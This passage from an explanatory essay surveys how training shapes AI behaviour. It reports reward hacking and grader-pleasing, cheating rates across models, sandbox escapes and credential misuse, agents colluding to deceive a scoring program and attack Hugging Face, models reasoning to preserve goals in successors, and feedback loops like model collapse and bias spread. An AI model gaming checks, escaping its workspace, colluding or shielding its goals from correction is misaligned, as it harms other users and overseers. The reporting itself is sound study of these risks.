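This gap tended to grow as training went on. It stayed small when neither opposing party was the grader, so the model had not just become more obedient to everyone. Later versions were also more likely to break a promise if they believed the grader rewarded finishing the task. In a separate check, training GPT-OSS to cheat raised its average gap on one coding style from 33 to 86 points.

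These versions of o3 had received no safety training, so the result doesn't describe the released model. But it supports Byrnes's claim that rewards can pull behaviour away from what users and developers ask for. OpenAI found that by the end of similar training, models sometimes reasoned about their situation so elaborately that researchers couldn't tell whether the models thought they were being tested.

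### Similar human data, very different conduct

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, found large differences in how often models cheat. If human writing largely determined how models behave, models trained on similar writing should cheat at similar rates. The tracker's cheating test places agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) in 25 scenarios. In one, an agent that had been asked to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was using. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the full range of results.

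| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide, running from 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, so the order of the best models means little. But chance can't explain the difference between 0.8% and 62.8%. Gray Swan sells private tests to AI developers, though it pays for its public ones itself.

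Anthropic's tests show a similar change within one family of models. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had used credentials or files from outside its permitted workspace in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. The workspace was deliberately easy to escape, so neither figure shows how often this happens in ordinary use. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) also reports the decline.

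Developers draw on much of the same public writing, and the human record can't have changed enough between two versions of Claude to explain such a drop. The more likely causes are the developers' choices, such as which tasks they train on, how carefully they fix faulty checkers and what they penalize. The models also differ in size and ability, so the comparison can't separate these causes. It is still evidence against the idea that human data guarantees honest conduct. Because some of the most capable models cheated least, it counts equally against the idea that training for competence must produce models that cheat.

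A low rate could also mean that a model has learned when not to cheat. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5.2 was more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes the model's behaviour outside tests harder to predict. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model can do well on a safety test because it tries to please graders. Automatic monitors also miss some cheating, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) treats its figures for cheating as lower bounds.

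Tests of single agents can also miss what happens in groups. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated workspace and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Faisal reports that about 1,200 of them, which were supposed to work separately, exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to deceive the scoring program.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to study how cheating spreads. In the first round, when agents had no earlier work to look at and knew that passing the visible tests was enough, 33% cheated. Of the agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated.

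The cheating also carried over to new problems. Of the agents who had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem with no earlier work to copy, compared with 32% of agents who had seen none. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. These agents learned from one another while working, without retraining, so a group can drift away from human standards even if its members seldom cheat alone.

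### Models that reason about their successors

In October 2026 the safety organization Apollo Research reported that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, occasionally reasons unprompted about how its actions during training will shape later models. It seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai trained the model by reinforcement learning on a larger and more varied set of tasks than its predecessor, but this doesn't establish that the extra tasks caused the reasoning.

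*Training agents on the aftermath of their actions* notes that models sometimes describe these successors as future versions of themselves. This reasoning may be harmless when a model has good goals, but Apollo warns that it could also preserve bad ones. Training on feedback assumes that a model's answers reveal the tendencies developers need to correct, and the reasoning weakens that assumption. Apollo observed it only occasionally, which is weak evidence of a lasting aim.

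### Learning from other models' output

Models also influence their successors without reasoning about them, because developers train new models partly on text that older ones generated. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* that this can make models worse. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, trained a second on the first one's output, and repeated this for several generations. When prompted with a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

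Training each model on text written by the previous one can cause model collapse, in which rare material disappears first. Suppose 1% of writers hold a certain opinion and each generation learns from 100 texts by the previous one. The chance that a sample omits the opinion is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Once it is gone, no later generation can recover it from the text alone. The process therefore fails to preserve disagreement even when no one prefers the majority's view.

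Developers rarely throw away all their human data. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in 2024 that collapse did not occur when they added each generation's output to the existing data instead of replacing it. In the simplest case they analysed mathematically, replacing the data makes the error after n generations n times as large. If the data accumulate, the error grows as 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, and never exceeds about 1.64 times the original. Total collapse is therefore avoidable, though smaller losses of variety could remain.

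People also choose which outputs to keep, for example by posting their favourite AI pictures online. Damien Ferbach and colleagues proved in 2024 that repeated training on such choices pushes a model towards what people prefer. If people choose from large batches according to the Bradley–Terry formula, each round multiplies an output's probability by e^score. After t rounds, the result matches RLHF with a penalty weight of 1 ÷ t.

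In the earlier example with a 60% majority, the model would therefore give the majority's answer 88% of the time after five rounds and 98% after ten. This happens even though nobody has built a reward model or decided that the majority should win. Ferbach and colleagues found that adding real data in every round can keep the process stable.

Carefully selecting a model's outputs doesn't remove every other trait the model passes on, as the number sequences that spread misalignment showed. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues told a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. After another copy of the model trained on those numbers, it named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Cloud and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, when a student model has the same starting point as its teacher, a small step towards matching the teacher's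 output on any material moves the student closer to the teacher in general.

*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that cheating exploits discovered by a capable model also spread to other models trained on its output. In several cases, these exploits were more persistent in models that had learned them through reinforcement learning than in models that had copied them.

Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that the behaviour of today's models may persist through generations of models. One model's successful solutions become training data for the next, which may also pick up attitudes that nobody selected. New models are also trained on what people write online about Claude or ChatGPT. Developers can probably train away a behaviour that is easy to notice, but Forethought expects general attitudes to be harder to change.

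People add to this persistence. A company that has spent months agreeing on rules for its model will be reluctant to reopen the discussion, and other firms build software that relies on the model refusing certain requests. Users become attached to a model, which made it hard for OpenAI to retire GPT-4o. The public might protest if a model that had always been politically impartial began to favour a government.

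Forethought is forecasting and has not measured how strong these forces are. Some of the behaviour they preserve may be good. But OpenAI writes its rules for the next three months at most, and if those rules persist much longer, future models will inherit decisions that were meant to be temporary.

### Biases that return to people

Just as recommenders can shape the choices they learn from, AI judgments can influence the people whose judgments train the next system. In experiments with 1,401 people, published in 2024, Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot tracked a bias as it passed from people to a machine and back to people. Participants glanced at 12 faces and said whether the group looked more happy or more sad. The groups were balanced overall, but people answered "sad" about 53% of the time.

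A neural network trained on their answers classified faces as "sad" about 65% of the time. The answers were noisy, so the network could predict them better by leaning towards the more common one when the faces were unclear. New participants then judged faces, saw the network's answer and could change their own. They did so in about a third of the cases where the network's answer differed from theirs. Their share of "sad" answers rose from 50% to about 56%.

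In the same experiments, people's bias did not grow significantly when they saw other people's answers instead of the network's, partly because they changed their minds much less often. A network trained on accurate labels did not develop the bias, and in a related task, an accurate AI made people more accurate. The feedback loop can therefore make people more biased or more accurate, depending on the system's answers.

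Glickman and Sharot didn't train another network on the newly biased answers, so their experiments covered only one cycle of the loop. Judging faces at a glance is also different from holding a moral view, which people can defend with reasons.

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), Tianyi Qiu and colleagues looked for a similar loop in opinions. They suggest that models learn people's beliefs, repeat them with added authority, and then learn from people who have become surer of them, until whole societies are stuck with false beliefs. Groups of simulated people could become locked into a shared belief this way. In records of real ChatGPT conversations, the researchers found that the variety of ideas dropped suddenly after some new versions appeared and stayed lower.

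The hypothesis predicts this, but a new version may also attract different users or encourage users to ask about different things. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to randomly assign people to different models, follow their opinions for months, and then train new models on what those people write.
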